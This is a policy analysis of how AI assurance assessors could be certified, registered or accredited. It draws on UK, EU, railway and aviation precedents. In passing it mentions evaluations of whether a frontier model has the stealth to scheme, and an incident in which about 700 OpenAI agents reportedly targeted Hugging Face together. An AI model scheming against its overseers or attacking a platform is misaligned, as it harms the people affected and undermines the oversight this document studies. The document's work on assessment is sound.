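The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market in 2024, and estimates that the sector employs 12,500 people. It does not know how good their work is, but cites a report by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

In its roadmap of September 2025, the government compared three ways to improve matters:

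| Route | What someone would check | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | A person's skills, knowledge and conduct | Firms could show that they employ competent people, and newcomers would have a career path | Suitable training is scarce, and the profession has no clear boundary with data science, cybersecurity and privacy |
| Certify assurance processes | A method, such as a bias audit | Customers would get more consistent services | Methods are still changing, and firms combine them differently for each client |
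| Accredit firms | An organisation's competence and impartiality | Firms would gain a recognised mark of quality | Services vary too much for general requirements, and there are few standards to apply |

The government thought professionals were the most promising place to start, but that it was too early to create a regulated profession. Cost and delay were arguments against certifying processes. A 2021 survey of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms had opted out because of the expense. A small assurance firm might struggle to pay for certification, and its method could be out of date by the time it was certified.

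The government hesitated to certify processes partly because experts disagree about best practice, but certifying auditors also requires some idea of what a good audit looks like. The preference for certifying people makes most sense if the credential begins with less disputed things, such as independence, honest reporting and basic statistics. A credential limited to these would be worth having, but it would provide little evidence of whether its holder could judge a difficult technical claim.

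The government cites the UK Cyber Security Council as an example to follow. The Council has one general standard of competence and commitment for the profession and recognises specialisms within it. The government suggests that the first specialism in AI assurance could be auditing, because auditing is relatively mature.

The government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to find out what auditors need to know. They found that every audit role requires knowledge of risks and how to reduce them, of legal and ethical compliance, and of the sector in which the AI system operates. All auditors must also be able to evaluate a system's effects on society. People who audit governance rely more on leadership and strategy, while those who assess the technology need a deeper understanding of complex AI systems.

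Many of these skills already appear in Britain's occupational standards, which describe what people in particular jobs should be able to do. But the standards don't mention AI assurance or set out the combination of skills an auditor needs. Courses in data science, internal audit and cybersecurity each teach part of it, and an aspiring auditor has to work out how to combine them. This is a fair argument for a common framework. The mix of skills also counts against a single title for all auditors, because a client who needs someone to test a model could hire an expert in company governance by mistake.

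### What practitioners told the Ada Lovelace Institute

Two months before the roadmap, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, published *Going pro?*, a study of how such a profession might develop. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, write technical standards, or train and certify others. They asked what AI assurance is for, what a profession could contribute, and what would make assurance work well.

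The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should test claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them. They also agreed on three kinds of expertise: technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management. They disagreed about practice. People from finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a formal check with defined standards and consequences, while others used it loosely because clients understood it. The term "third-party" has no fixed meaning either. The government applies it to outside firms that clients hire, but Groves and colleagues would call those firms second-party because they have a contract with the client.

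Few people have deep expertise in all three areas, so the interviewees preferred teams of specialists to generalists who know a little of each. This is a problem for any register of individuals, because a team of well-qualified people can still miss an issue that no member's expertise covers. Groves and colleagues argue that being able to explain one's work to people in other disciplines is a necessary skill. A lawyer may have to help an engineer turn a legal duty into a test, and the engineer may have to explain what the result does not prove.

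Almost everyone interviewed thought certification would help in some form, but they raised several doubts. A client who can't judge an auditor's work may not be able to judge the auditor's certificate either. Experienced people with plenty of work have little reason to sit an exam, so a certificate could end up identifying its holder as a beginner. A general certificate might also lead its holder to take on work in medicine or finance without knowing enough about the field, and wrongly pass a dangerous system as safe.

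Many of the interviewees' complaints were about the standards that auditors would have to apply. One auditor criticised ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company can meet some of its criteria with almost no effort or with an enormous amount, and the auditor said one could "build a Walmart between the two". An auditor may apply such a standard correctly and still learn little about whether the system is safe.

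New York City's law on hiring software shows how this can happen with a numerical test as well. The law requires an independent bias audit using a measure called the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30% of one group and 50% of the most-selected group, the ratio is 0.6. A tool that picked candidates at random would tend to score close to 1, the best possible result, but would be useless for finding good employees. As one interviewee pointed out, the ratio doesn't measure accuracy. An exam could easily check whether auditors can calculate the ratio, but it would be more useful to check whether they notice this omission.

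The interviewees thought frontier AI would need yet another set of skills. One estimated offhand that methods for evaluating agents, AI systems that act with some autonomy, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Agents have since become a standard way of using frontier models, so if the estimate was even roughly right, a certificate based on 2024 methods would cover little of what an assessor now has to do.

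Groves and colleagues still favour certification, and recommend separate tracks for skills such as technical testing, risk management and legal evaluation. People could add tracks as their careers developed, and would have to renew them. British toxicologists, for example, must renew their registration every five years. The tracks resemble the specialisms in cybersecurity and the annexes for higher-risk buildings, and would help show clients what a person can do. Groves and colleagues also call for a way to deal with malpractice, which two interviewees thought regulators could provide.

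Fifteen interviews can reveal disagreements but can't show how common each view is. Several interviewees also had something to gain, including the heads of BABL AI and ForHumanity, two organisations that certify auditors. When Groves and colleagues asked who should run certification, many interviewees suggested their own organisation. Groves and colleagues acknowledge these interests and describe their evidence as partial. The doubts about certification are perhaps the most credible part of the study, because some came from people who make their living from it.

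### What today's certificates cover

Several organisations already offer credentials in AI assurance. BABL AI and ForHumanity train auditors and certify them against their own programmes. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a course and certificate in AI governance, drawing on its long experience of training data protection officers. The IAAA, an association of algorithm auditors, provides training and a code of conduct. BCS has a foundation certificate in building AI ethically, and the Alliance for Data Science Professionals certifies data scientists.

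The IAPP certificate is mainly for people who manage AI inside an organisation, and governance courses tend to focus more on policy and regulation than on measuring how a system behaves. The auditing programmes are closer to an assessor's work, but most of the established methods they can draw on come from checking conventional systems, such as hiring software, for known problems like bias.

The UK government found the quality of existing certificates hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by UKAS issues any of them. IRSE's licences have that outside check. Without it, a buyer has to rely on the issuer's claim that the exam is demanding and the marking is fair.

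Neither the government nor Groves and colleagues identify a certificate that tests whether someone can assess a frontier safety claim. A candidate could know the EU's AI Act thoroughly and run a competent bias audit, yet be unable to judge whether Google DeepMind's test tasks show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth to do severe harm. Groves and colleagues suggest that universities could offer modules on specialised subjects, such as evaluating whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. These would help with evaluation, but an assessor must also decide how much a result proves.

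### The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium

The government launched a consortium in June 2026 to lay the foundations of the profession. BCS will lead it for an initial year, with Emma McGuigan as chair. BCS's launch statement lists the other founding organisations as UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. Two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall, complete the core group. The trade association techUK leads a separate group that represents industry.

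The consortium has five strands of work, each with something to deliver in the first year:

- a framework of skills and competencies for AI assurance professionals
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering or recognising people who follow it
- a statement of the information that assessors need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on working with other countries' schemes
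- recommendations on how to build and formally recognise the profession

The work on access to information may prove as important as the work on credentials. Even a highly competent assessor can do little without access to the system, and AI companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold information. Confidentiality would also affect any future register, because AI assessors might not be able to show a review panel examples of their past work, as engineers usually can. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

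BCS has a stake in the outcome. It already wants AI practitioners to be professionally registered, ideally with chartered status, and has called for registration to be a condition of all public-sector technology roles. After the roadmap appeared, BCS noted that its recommendations featured throughout. The consortium's final strand is supposed to weigh certification against registration, but BCS already describes a professional register as "a likely mechanism" for the code of ethics. A register could still be a good idea, and BCS is an obvious choice to lead because it has experience of registering IT professionals. But the consortium would be more convincing if it explained what would persuade it not to recommend a register.

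There is also little sign yet of what the framework will contain. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the first-year mandate consists of the code, the framework and the work on information, and the consortium does not appear to have finished any of them. O'Sullivan's *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (2026) reports that in late September BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, was still describing the task as helping to build foundations.

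Logan compared AI assurance with medicine and law, where societies introduced qualifications and oversight after learning what harm untested expertise could cause. BCS had also surveyed its members, and four in five wanted some form of recognised ethical training or certification. Because these members had already chosen to join a professional body, they would be expected to favour such recognition more than practitioners in general.

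Logan illustrated the urgency with an incident in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents together targeted Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident is a good argument for stronger scrutiny of frontier developers but a less obvious one for a register. Nothing in O'Sullivan's account suggests that an incompetent assessor had approved the agents, or that anyone outside OpenAI had assessed them.

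The consortium mainly aims to help organisations adopt AI with confidence. Its core group reflects this aim, with expertise in standards, measurement and professional conduct but no organisation whose main work is testing frontier models. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool needs to know whether the tool works for its patients, whereas an assessor of frontier AI may need to examine a model that nobody outside the company can buy. One model evaluator told Groves and colleagues that developers have an incentive to treat safety as something to settle before release, even though some of the most serious dangers could arise while they are still using the model internally. A skills framework written for buyers of AI products could leave out the work of assessing unreleased models.

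## Checking each assessor against published criteria

A register can confirm that someone is a sound professional, but somebody still has to decide whether they suit a particular assessment. British guidance on safety-critical systems mostly leaves that decision to the employer or client, who uses criteria published by professional bodies to work out what the job demands and whether a candidate can do it.

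### Why the buyer might judge best

The main argument is that competence depends on the system, and the buyer knows the system. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published *Managing competence for safety-related systems* with the IET and BCS in 2007. It gives connecting wires according to a diagram as an example of a skill that transfers well, so an outside body can readily test and certify it. Safety assessment is more like writing safety software, a skill that transfers badly. Someone who programs car engines well may not know how a computer-controlled suspension can fail, and HSE would not consider them fully competent to program one until they did, even though both jobs are in the same industry.

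A check at each appointment is also more up to date than a licence or registration that lasts for years, because the client can ask the assessor about methods that appeared last month. That would be a considerable advantage in frontier AI.

The buyer can still use certificates, which HSE treats as evidence that reduces the work of checking someone but doesn't replace it. An employer should ask whether the exam covered real experience in a similar setting, and whether it came straight after a course, since it may then have tested only short-term memory. Generowicz (2013), in *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment*, argues that even respected qualifications in functional safety (the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly) essentially show training and knowledge, not competence. Generowicz holds one of these qualifications.

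Knowing the system does not guarantee a good decision, of course, as the gap in Network Rail's instructions to the Cambrian assessor showed.

### From the 1999 criteria to the 2016 code

HSE commissioned the first criteria in the 1990s. BCS developed them with the Institution of Electrical Engineers, the IET's forerunner, which published them in 1999 as *Competence Criteria for Safety-Related System Practitioners*. According to the newsletter *Safety Systems* (2007), the IET's 2007 edition was a rewrite to match HSE's new guidance on managing competence, which had taken two years to prepare. The criteria describe what a competent person can do. The guidance contains no criteria of its own and explains how an employer should use them, in four phases and 15 principles:

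| Phase | Principles | What the employer does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 | Decides which work to cover, according to the risk if someone does it badly |
| Design | 2–3 | Chooses criteria and sets repeatable procedures |
| Operate | 4–13 | Recruits, assesses and trains staff, gives them only work they are competent to do, monitors them, and responds to failures and changes |
| Audit and review | 14–15 | Checks that the system works and improves it |

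In the operating phase, employers should give staff the authority to refuse work they have not been assessed for. They should also assess the assessors themselves and make sure that suppliers' staff are competent. When someone performs badly, the employer should find out why, and consider commercial pressure and poor leadership as well as the person's own shortcomings.

HSE also says one assessment isn't enough, because work becomes almost automatic with experience, and people can lose sight of their limits again when technology moves on or they slip into bad habits. Each assessment should therefore have an expiry date and a note of any restrictions. In HSE's sample record, an experienced software designer has presented a design for controlling a sequence of operations in a car plant. His assessor notes that he has no specific expertise in designing shutdown systems. That note would be more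 useful than a job title to a manager looking for someone to design an emergency shutdown.

The criteria place people at three levels, which the ISA Working Group also recommends for assessors:

- A supervised practitioner knows enough about good practice to do the work under someone more experienced.
- A practitioner has demonstrated experience, can work without supervision, and keeps up with developments.
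- An expert understands why people do things as they do, knows how systems have failed in the past, and can work in novel situations.

Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, thought these levels were nearly useless. His reply to an IET consultation, *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners* (Rae, 2014), uses a made-up technique called "flobbing" to explain why. Flobbing, teaching it, buying it as an informed customer and reviewing someone else's flobbing are four separate abilities, which people acquire and demonstrate in different ways. A single scale from supervised practitioner to expert doesn't show these differences.

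This is a good objection to giving a person one overall level. It is weaker when an employer sets a level for each criterion, because the criteria already separate some of these abilities, such as doing a hazard analysis and assessing somebody else's. Rae's broader complaint was that guidelines without a proper scheme behind them will always be too vague, and that the IET had shown no willingness to run one. Rae preferred the Safety and Reliability Society's accreditation scheme.

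The IET later published a longer document, the 138-page *Code of Practice* (2016), but not the kind of scheme Rae wanted. The code sets out the competencies expected for specific tasks and the evidence needed to prove them. The IET presents it as a way for companies to assess staff and teams, recruit engineers, reassure clients, comply with regulations and avoid litigation.

### What the 2013 framework expects of an assessor

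The ISA Working Group's framework of 2013 adapts the IET criteria for ISAs. It divides competence into technical skill, behaviour and knowledge, and refers to 15 criteria written for assessors, numbered ISA1 to ISA15:

| Kind of competence | Criteria for assessors | What else the framework includes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | ISA1 appreciating scope and context; ISA2 selecting a strategy; ISA3 planning; ISA4 safety auditing; ISA5 reviewing documents; ISA6 assessing safety analysis; ISA8 producing reports; ISA13 functional safety practices; ISA14 principles of functional safety assurance | Hazard and risk analysis, safety requirements, validation, compiling a safety case |
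| Behavioural | ISA7 forming a judgement; ISA9 managing outcomes; ISA10 working methodically; ISA11 eliciting information; ISA12 communicating; ISA15 professional standing and integrity | Running meetings, noticing when independence is at risk |
| Knowledge | None | The industry and its technology, laws and standards, and related disciplines such as software and human factors |

The last row supports leaving the choice to the buyer. None of the 15 criteria falls under knowledge, so a candidate could satisfy all of them and know nothing about the system being assessed. Someone has to specify the required knowledge separately for each assessment.

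Under ISA6, an assessor of safety analysis need not be able to do everything the analysts do. For example, many projects hold a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through a design asking what would happen if each part did not behave as intended. The ISA Working Group expects assessors to benefit from understanding such a study, but they do not necessarily need to be able to run one. This is similar to Rae's distinction between doing and reviewing.

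Under the framework, buyers do not usually specify behaviour, but an organisation that employs ISAs should add it to the criteria for its own staff. This is sensible because an employer sees someone's conduct over years, while a buyer might see it for an hour. However, the buyer then relies on the assessor's employer for evidence of judgement and integrity, and the employer wants to win the contract. The group also suggests that people who want to become ISAs begin by assessing themselves against ISA1 to ISA14. The omission of ISA15, on integrity, may be a slip, though self-assessment would be a weak test of integrity because few people would give themselves a low rating.

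Candidates can support their claims with projects described in a CV, records of examined courses, qualifications, peer-reviewed papers, and work on standards or safety committees. Of these, only the projects need involve an actual assessment. A client may ask for the documents behind the claims or interview the candidate about them. An assessor should also justify their competence in writing for each assessment, for instance in the work plan.

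Checks should be more rigorous where failure would do more harm, the system must meet a higher level of safety integrity, or the design, design methods or application are new. A lead assessor usually needs higher levels of competence, plus either a set number of years in the field or a qualification such as Chartered Engineer. If a team carries out the assessment, its members must together have the competence the job requires, and subcontractors must meet the same requirements as everyone else.

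### A port chooses an assessor

Suppose a port wants to buy driverless vehicles that move containers around a yard where people also work on foot. Their software combines camera and laser readings to detect anyone in the way. The port needs an ISA to judge the supplier's claim that the vehicles are safe enough.

The port begins by describing the system. The vehicles are new to ports where people are on foot, most of the safety depends on software, and a mistake could kill someone. The supplier changes the software every month. The yard is often wet, and floodlights shine into the cameras at night. The port uses this description to select the competencies it needs. Because this use of the vehicles is new, it wants a lead assessor at expert level and decides to inspect the evidence rather than accept a CV.

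The leading candidate is a Chartered Engineer who has assessed railway signalling software for 15 years.

| What the port needs | What the candidate offers | What the port decides |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a software supplier (ISA4) | Reports from three signalling projects and an examined auditing course | Accepts this after reading one of the reports |
| Assessing safety analysis (ISA6) | Reviews of hazard analyses for signalling | Accepts the general skill, but asks how it would apply to software that may fail to recognise a person |
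| Knowledge of camera and laser detection | A certificate from a two-day course | Does not accept this, because the exam came at the end of the course and involved no real project |
| Knowledge of ports | None | Looks for someone else to provide it |
| Forming a judgement and integrity (ISA7 and ISA15) | A reference from a former client | Interviews the candidate about a project that rejected their findings |

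The port asks for a team instead of rejecting the candidate, because somebody who knows detection software may never have audited a supplier. The signalling assessor will lead the team, with a specialist in detection software and a former port safety manager from another company. The port's own safety manager can explain how the yard works but isn't independent enough to join. The lead assessor then sets out in the assessment plan how the team covers each requirement and who will check what happens after the monthly software changes.

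The port found the gap in the candidate's knowledge only because someone there understood that recognising a person in the rain is a different problem from setting a railway signal. A less knowledgeable port might have accepted "15 years of safety-critical software" without checking further.

### What can go wrong

The approach works worst for the buyers who most need help. The ISA Working Group accepts that buyers must themselves be competent to assess the evidence, and advises those who are not to use a safety adviser. Choosing the adviser is the same problem again, though it may be easier because a good adviser can help with many appointments and a professional register offers somewhere to start. Checking each appointment works better when someone else has already done part of the checking, and the group also tells buyers to use any accreditation scheme that already exists in their industry.

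An employer can also follow a sound procedure and still assess the wrong thing, as OSL Rail did when it worked on the Waterloo tester's technical skills but not his judgement. Under HSE's principles, employers should find out why someone failed, and doing so properly might have led OSL Rail to a different plan.

The criteria are voluntary. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, requires staff to be competent but does not specify how employers should define or assess competence. HSE describes its guidance as not compulsory, but an employer who follows it will normally be doing enough to comply with the laws on competence that HSE enforces, and inspectors may refer to it as good practice. Companies therefore have a reason to adopt the criteria, but this depends on having an inspector who might ask to see the records.

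The 61508 Association, a membership body for people who work with that standard, reports in its *Competence Guidelines* that readers generally found the IET's code daunting, and advises them to take the parts they need. Many people also find it daunting to set up the kind of management system that HSE describes. The IET published a simpler framework in 2022 to help people get started. Selecting parts of the code is practical, but two companies that both claim to follow it may then have checked quite different things. Rae found the earlier criteria too vague and readers found their more detailed successor daunting, so it may be hard to write one document that is precise enough for an assessor and short enough for a busy buyer.

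### Qualified evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union takes a similar approach to frontier AI. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

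The final text of that chapter, in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), commits developers to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to their own testing. To be adequately qualified, evaluators must:

- have significant expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models
- have appropriate information security
- agree to protect commercial secrets, if they need access to them

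The chapter also gives examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation teams, any of which may be enough to show technical or subject expertise: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk; having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if that field is new, study or experience elsewhere.

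These requirements are easier to check than ISA7, forming a judgement, but they reveal less. A doctorate in virology would help someone decide whether a model's advice on growing a virus was correct, but it would not show that they could tell whether the developer's test was too easy. The requirements are also better suited to people who test models than to people who judge a whole safety argument. An evaluator could meet all of them without having reviewed a safety case, which is the work METR did on Anthropic's risk reports.

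The chapter requires that evaluators not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and that they reach their conclusions free from its control. It sets no limit on the share of an evaluator's income that may come from one developer, so someone has to decide when a large client has made the evaluator dependent.

A developer can do without external evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that already counts as a safe reference for the same risk. It can also do without them if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint anyone adequately qualified. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter does not specify how much difference this should make. A high standard for evaluators could therefore lead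 to less outside testing, because a developer could reject every applicant as unqualified, widen its safety margin slightly and release the model.

However, the developer's report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, must either justify the absence of external evaluators or explain the choice of evaluator by reference to the qualification criteria. The AI Office receives this report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The European arrangement is stronger in this respect, because British buyers have no general duty to explain their choice of ISA to a regulator.

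It still needs a regulator that can recognise a poor explanation. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and for the Commission to change how it recruits. They warned that the Commission would lose the best candidates to bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute if it relied on ordinary government hiring.

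Some campaigners wanted developers to have less discretion. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a response to an earlier draft, Soder and Oueslati (2025) proposed external assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators. The final text resembles the first proposal, but it gives four weeks only as an example of a reasonable search period and adds the exemption for similarly safe models. It does not require evaluators to be accredited.

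Developers also commit to giving independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, and to publishing suitable criteria for choosing among applicants. Each developer writes its own criteria, so the same evaluator could qualify at one company but not at another.

### The Frontier Model Forum's guidance

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, describes in more detail what assessors need. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the skills depend on the job:

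| Kind of assessment | What the assessor does | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Reruns the developer's tests | Technical knowledge of AI, knowledge of the risk, and statistics |
| Methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure what they are supposed to | Deep expertise in both evaluation and the risk |
| Holistic review | Follows the reasoning from the evidence to the safety claim | Knowledge of the risk, experience with structured safety arguments, and enough independence to challenge assumptions |
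| Open-ended assessment | Designs and runs new tests | Skill at drawing out a model's abilities, and experience of modelling threats |
| Adversarial testing | Tries to defeat the model's safeguards | Experience of attacking systems, and knowledge of the risk |

A holistic review is closest to an ISA's work. The Forum lists errors that these reviewers should catch, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or relying on a conclusion to support one of its own premises. This list describes the skill better than anything in the EU's qualifications, and a developer could use it to write interview questions.

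Outside experts may also join a developer's team to design tests in fields where the company lacks expertise, such as biosecurity. The Forum counts this as third-party assessment too, but under the British standard, someone who designed the tests should not then act as the independent assessor of a safety claim that depends on them.

The Forum expects all assessors to show that they can handle sensitive information before they receive it. But unlike the British framework, it does not set levels of competence or list the evidence that would prove each skill. Its report describes what member companies do or have considered, and acknowledges that qualification and accreditation standards are at an early stage. Few organisations can do this work, and few people combine skill at testing models with deep knowledge of a particular risk. A developer that applied the table strictly might therefore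 find nobody who qualifies, and under the EU Code it could then go ahead without an outside evaluator.

The Forum's members also differ from the port because they are AI developers choosing who will judge their own claims. They know their models better than anyone, whereas the port knows less about the vehicles than their supplier does. But the port has good reason to want a demanding assessor, because its own workers will be in the yard.

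## Approving the organisation instead of the person

The port in the last example had to find three assessors from different backgrounds and coordinate them itself. An accreditation body can spare buyers much of that work by approving a firm that already has the people. The firm then decides whom to send.

### What a firm can offer

The review of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming took six people about four person-months and covered only one risk from one model. Unlike an assessor working alone, a firm can put a statistician, a security specialist and a biologist on the same assessment, and ask a colleague who took no part to challenge their conclusion.

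Frontier AI adds a security problem. An assessor may need to read research that a competitor would pay for, or test whether a model gives usable instructions for growing a virus. A firm can vet its staff and maintain secure rooms and computers, which few freelancers could afford. It can also keep its files, and investigators could reconstruct the Cambrian assessor's reasoning years later because the correspondence still existed. A firm with twenty clients can afford to lose one, while a freelancer with a single client may hesitate to fail that client's system.

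However, approving a firm reveals little about the person who will make the decision. Lloyd's Register Rail closed the observation that mattered even though it was a firm and not an individual. A firm can advertise its most experienced people and then send junior ones. Accreditation is useful only if it covers how the firm chooses and supervises its staff.

### How a railway assessment body gains accreditation

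The common safety method, a regulation that Britain kept after it left the EU, requires this kind of independent assessment on European railways. It applies when a railway company or supplier, called the proposer, makes a significant change to equipment, operations or organisation. To decide whether a change is significant, the proposer considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and how hard it would be to reverse.

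The proposer then identifies the hazards and shows that each is acceptable. It can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in safe use, or estimate the risk directly. Ansaldo STS argued by comparison on the Cambrian lines, citing the French high-speed railway. An independent assessment body checks how the proposer carried out this work and whether the results are sound.

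A national safety authority can sometimes act as the assessment body, but a private firm in Britain would normally seek accreditation from UKAS. Suppose a company of 30 engineers wants to assess changes to signalling:

1. The company chooses the parts of the railway it wants to cover. It might apply for signalling and leave out trains and track.
2. It writes down what each role requires, and how it selects, trains, authorises and monitors the people who fill it.
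3. UKAS reads these procedures, visits the company, examines its reports and watches some of its staff at work.
4. The company corrects any failings, and UKAS publishes a schedule of the work for which it is accredited.
5. UKAS returns about once a year and repeats the full assessment every four years. It can suspend the accreditation, narrow it or withdraw it.

Individual competence enters at the second and third steps. The company must meet ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. New inspectors need an induction and a period of work under experienced colleagues, and someone competent must observe them. The company may not pay inspectors in a way that could influence their findings. The railway regulation also requires the assessment body to understand risk management, the part of the railway that is changing, and how to audit safety and quality systems.

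The regulation also treats the overall consistency of a safety argument as a separate area of competence. An assessment body accredited for it has to check whether the proposer coordinated the work and fitted the changed system safely into the rest of the railway. Nobody had clear responsibility for that at Waterloo. An assessor of a frontier AI safety case has a similar task, since the tests for stealth and for awareness mean little until someone has checked that the argument needs both.

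UKAS approves the assessment body's procedure for choosing assessors and tests the result on a sample. If the body hires a new assessor the following week, UKAS relies on it to apply that procedure properly. A visit might also miss a rare bad decision. Even a well-run body cannot veto the change, because the proposer can reject part of its report as long as it justifies and documents the disagreement.

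### Why certifying an AI management system is a different job

Accredited bodies can already audit an AI company and certify its management system against ISO/IEC 42001. This standard describes what a management system for AI should contain, including policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a process for correcting faults. UKAS accredits certification bodies under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for organisations that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know.

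By September 2025, UKAS had seven certification bodies close to accreditation for this work and another 12 in a second group. It was watching auditors carry out assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India. Accreditation therefore also involves checking the competence of individuals, much as approval does on the railway.

But these auditors judge how a company works, and a safety case is an argument about a particular model. If Google DeepMind applied for a certificate, an auditor could ask whether it had a procedure for assessing the risk of scheming, whether the right people had approved the results, and whether anyone had acted on them. The answers could all be satisfactory even if the tests for stealth were far too easy. An auditor would need to understand model evaluation to decide that they were too easy, and the management standard does not set a safe level of stealth.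 The certificate also lasts three years, with annual checks, and a company can release several models in that time.

The railway's standard for inspection bodies would suit the work better, because it lets an inspector examine a particular product and use professional judgement where the requirements are general. An accreditor would still need to know how to recognise good judgement about a frontier model, and the UK government thinks AI assurance services vary too much for general accreditation requirements.

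### The Boeing 737 MAX as a test of approving organisations

In aircraft certification, the United States has tried approving individuals, then organisations, and then both. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every calculation behind a new airliner, so the law allows it to delegate some of the work. For decades it relied heavily on designated engineering representatives, experienced engineers it appointed individually to approve technical data in a speciality such as structures or engines. Many worked for the manufacturer whose data they approved, but the FAA chose them and could end their appointments.

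In 2005 the FAA introduced Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a company apply to run a unit that acts on the FAA's behalf. The FAA approves the unit's procedures and supervises it, but under the original rules the company selected the unit's members. This was meant to let FAA engineers spend less time vetting individuals and more on the newest and riskiest features of a design. But in 2011 the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the change had reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who did its work.

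Boeing had received its authorisation in 2009. Its unit grew to about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 40.

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which could move the tail surface to push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time to detect when the nose was too high. Boeing originally intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

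The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. It also found signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Several people authorised to represent the FAA inside Boeing knew about this, and none of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit members who responded reported potential undue pressure.

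These people mostly had enough technical knowledge. The problem was that information did not leave the company, and an examination would not have fixed that. But how Boeing's engineers got their authority probably mattered, because an engineer whom the FAA chooses and supervises has an established contact there.

A third inquiry, however, by a committee the Transportation Secretary had appointed, concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should keep it. This conclusion has some support, since American airliners had an excellent safety record while delegation was growing. We also can't tell from the crashes what would have happened under the older system, whose designees were often paid by Boeing too. Direct government control had failures as well. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with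 Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787.

With the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress kept the approved organisations but brought back approval of individuals. Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each person an aircraft designer selects for its unit before they can join. The FAA must also assign its own specialists to advise unit members, and companies may not interfere with members' work for the agency.

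An expert panel created by the same law reviewed Boeing again and reported in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised its unit, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but the panel found that some remained, particularly over pay and the order of layoffs. Federal approval can keep unsuitable people out of a unit, but the company still pays its members.

Boeing's unit approved Boeing's own designs, so it was more like a developer's internal safety team than like METR or a railway assessment body. The 737 MAX is therefore poor evidence against accrediting outside firms. It is better evidence about what happens when a regulator stops choosing the people who approve designs and also loses track of the technology. A regulator of outside firms could make both mistakes.

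### Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits will begin in 2028. Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026) reports that the Massachusetts Senate has voted to require independent evaluations of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill has no such provision, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree.

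The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the new auditors to accounting firms. The comparison is a demanding one, because American states license accountants individually, and a firm that audits a listed company must also register with a national oversight board. Accountants work from detailed standards, and frontier AI auditors have nothing as settled.

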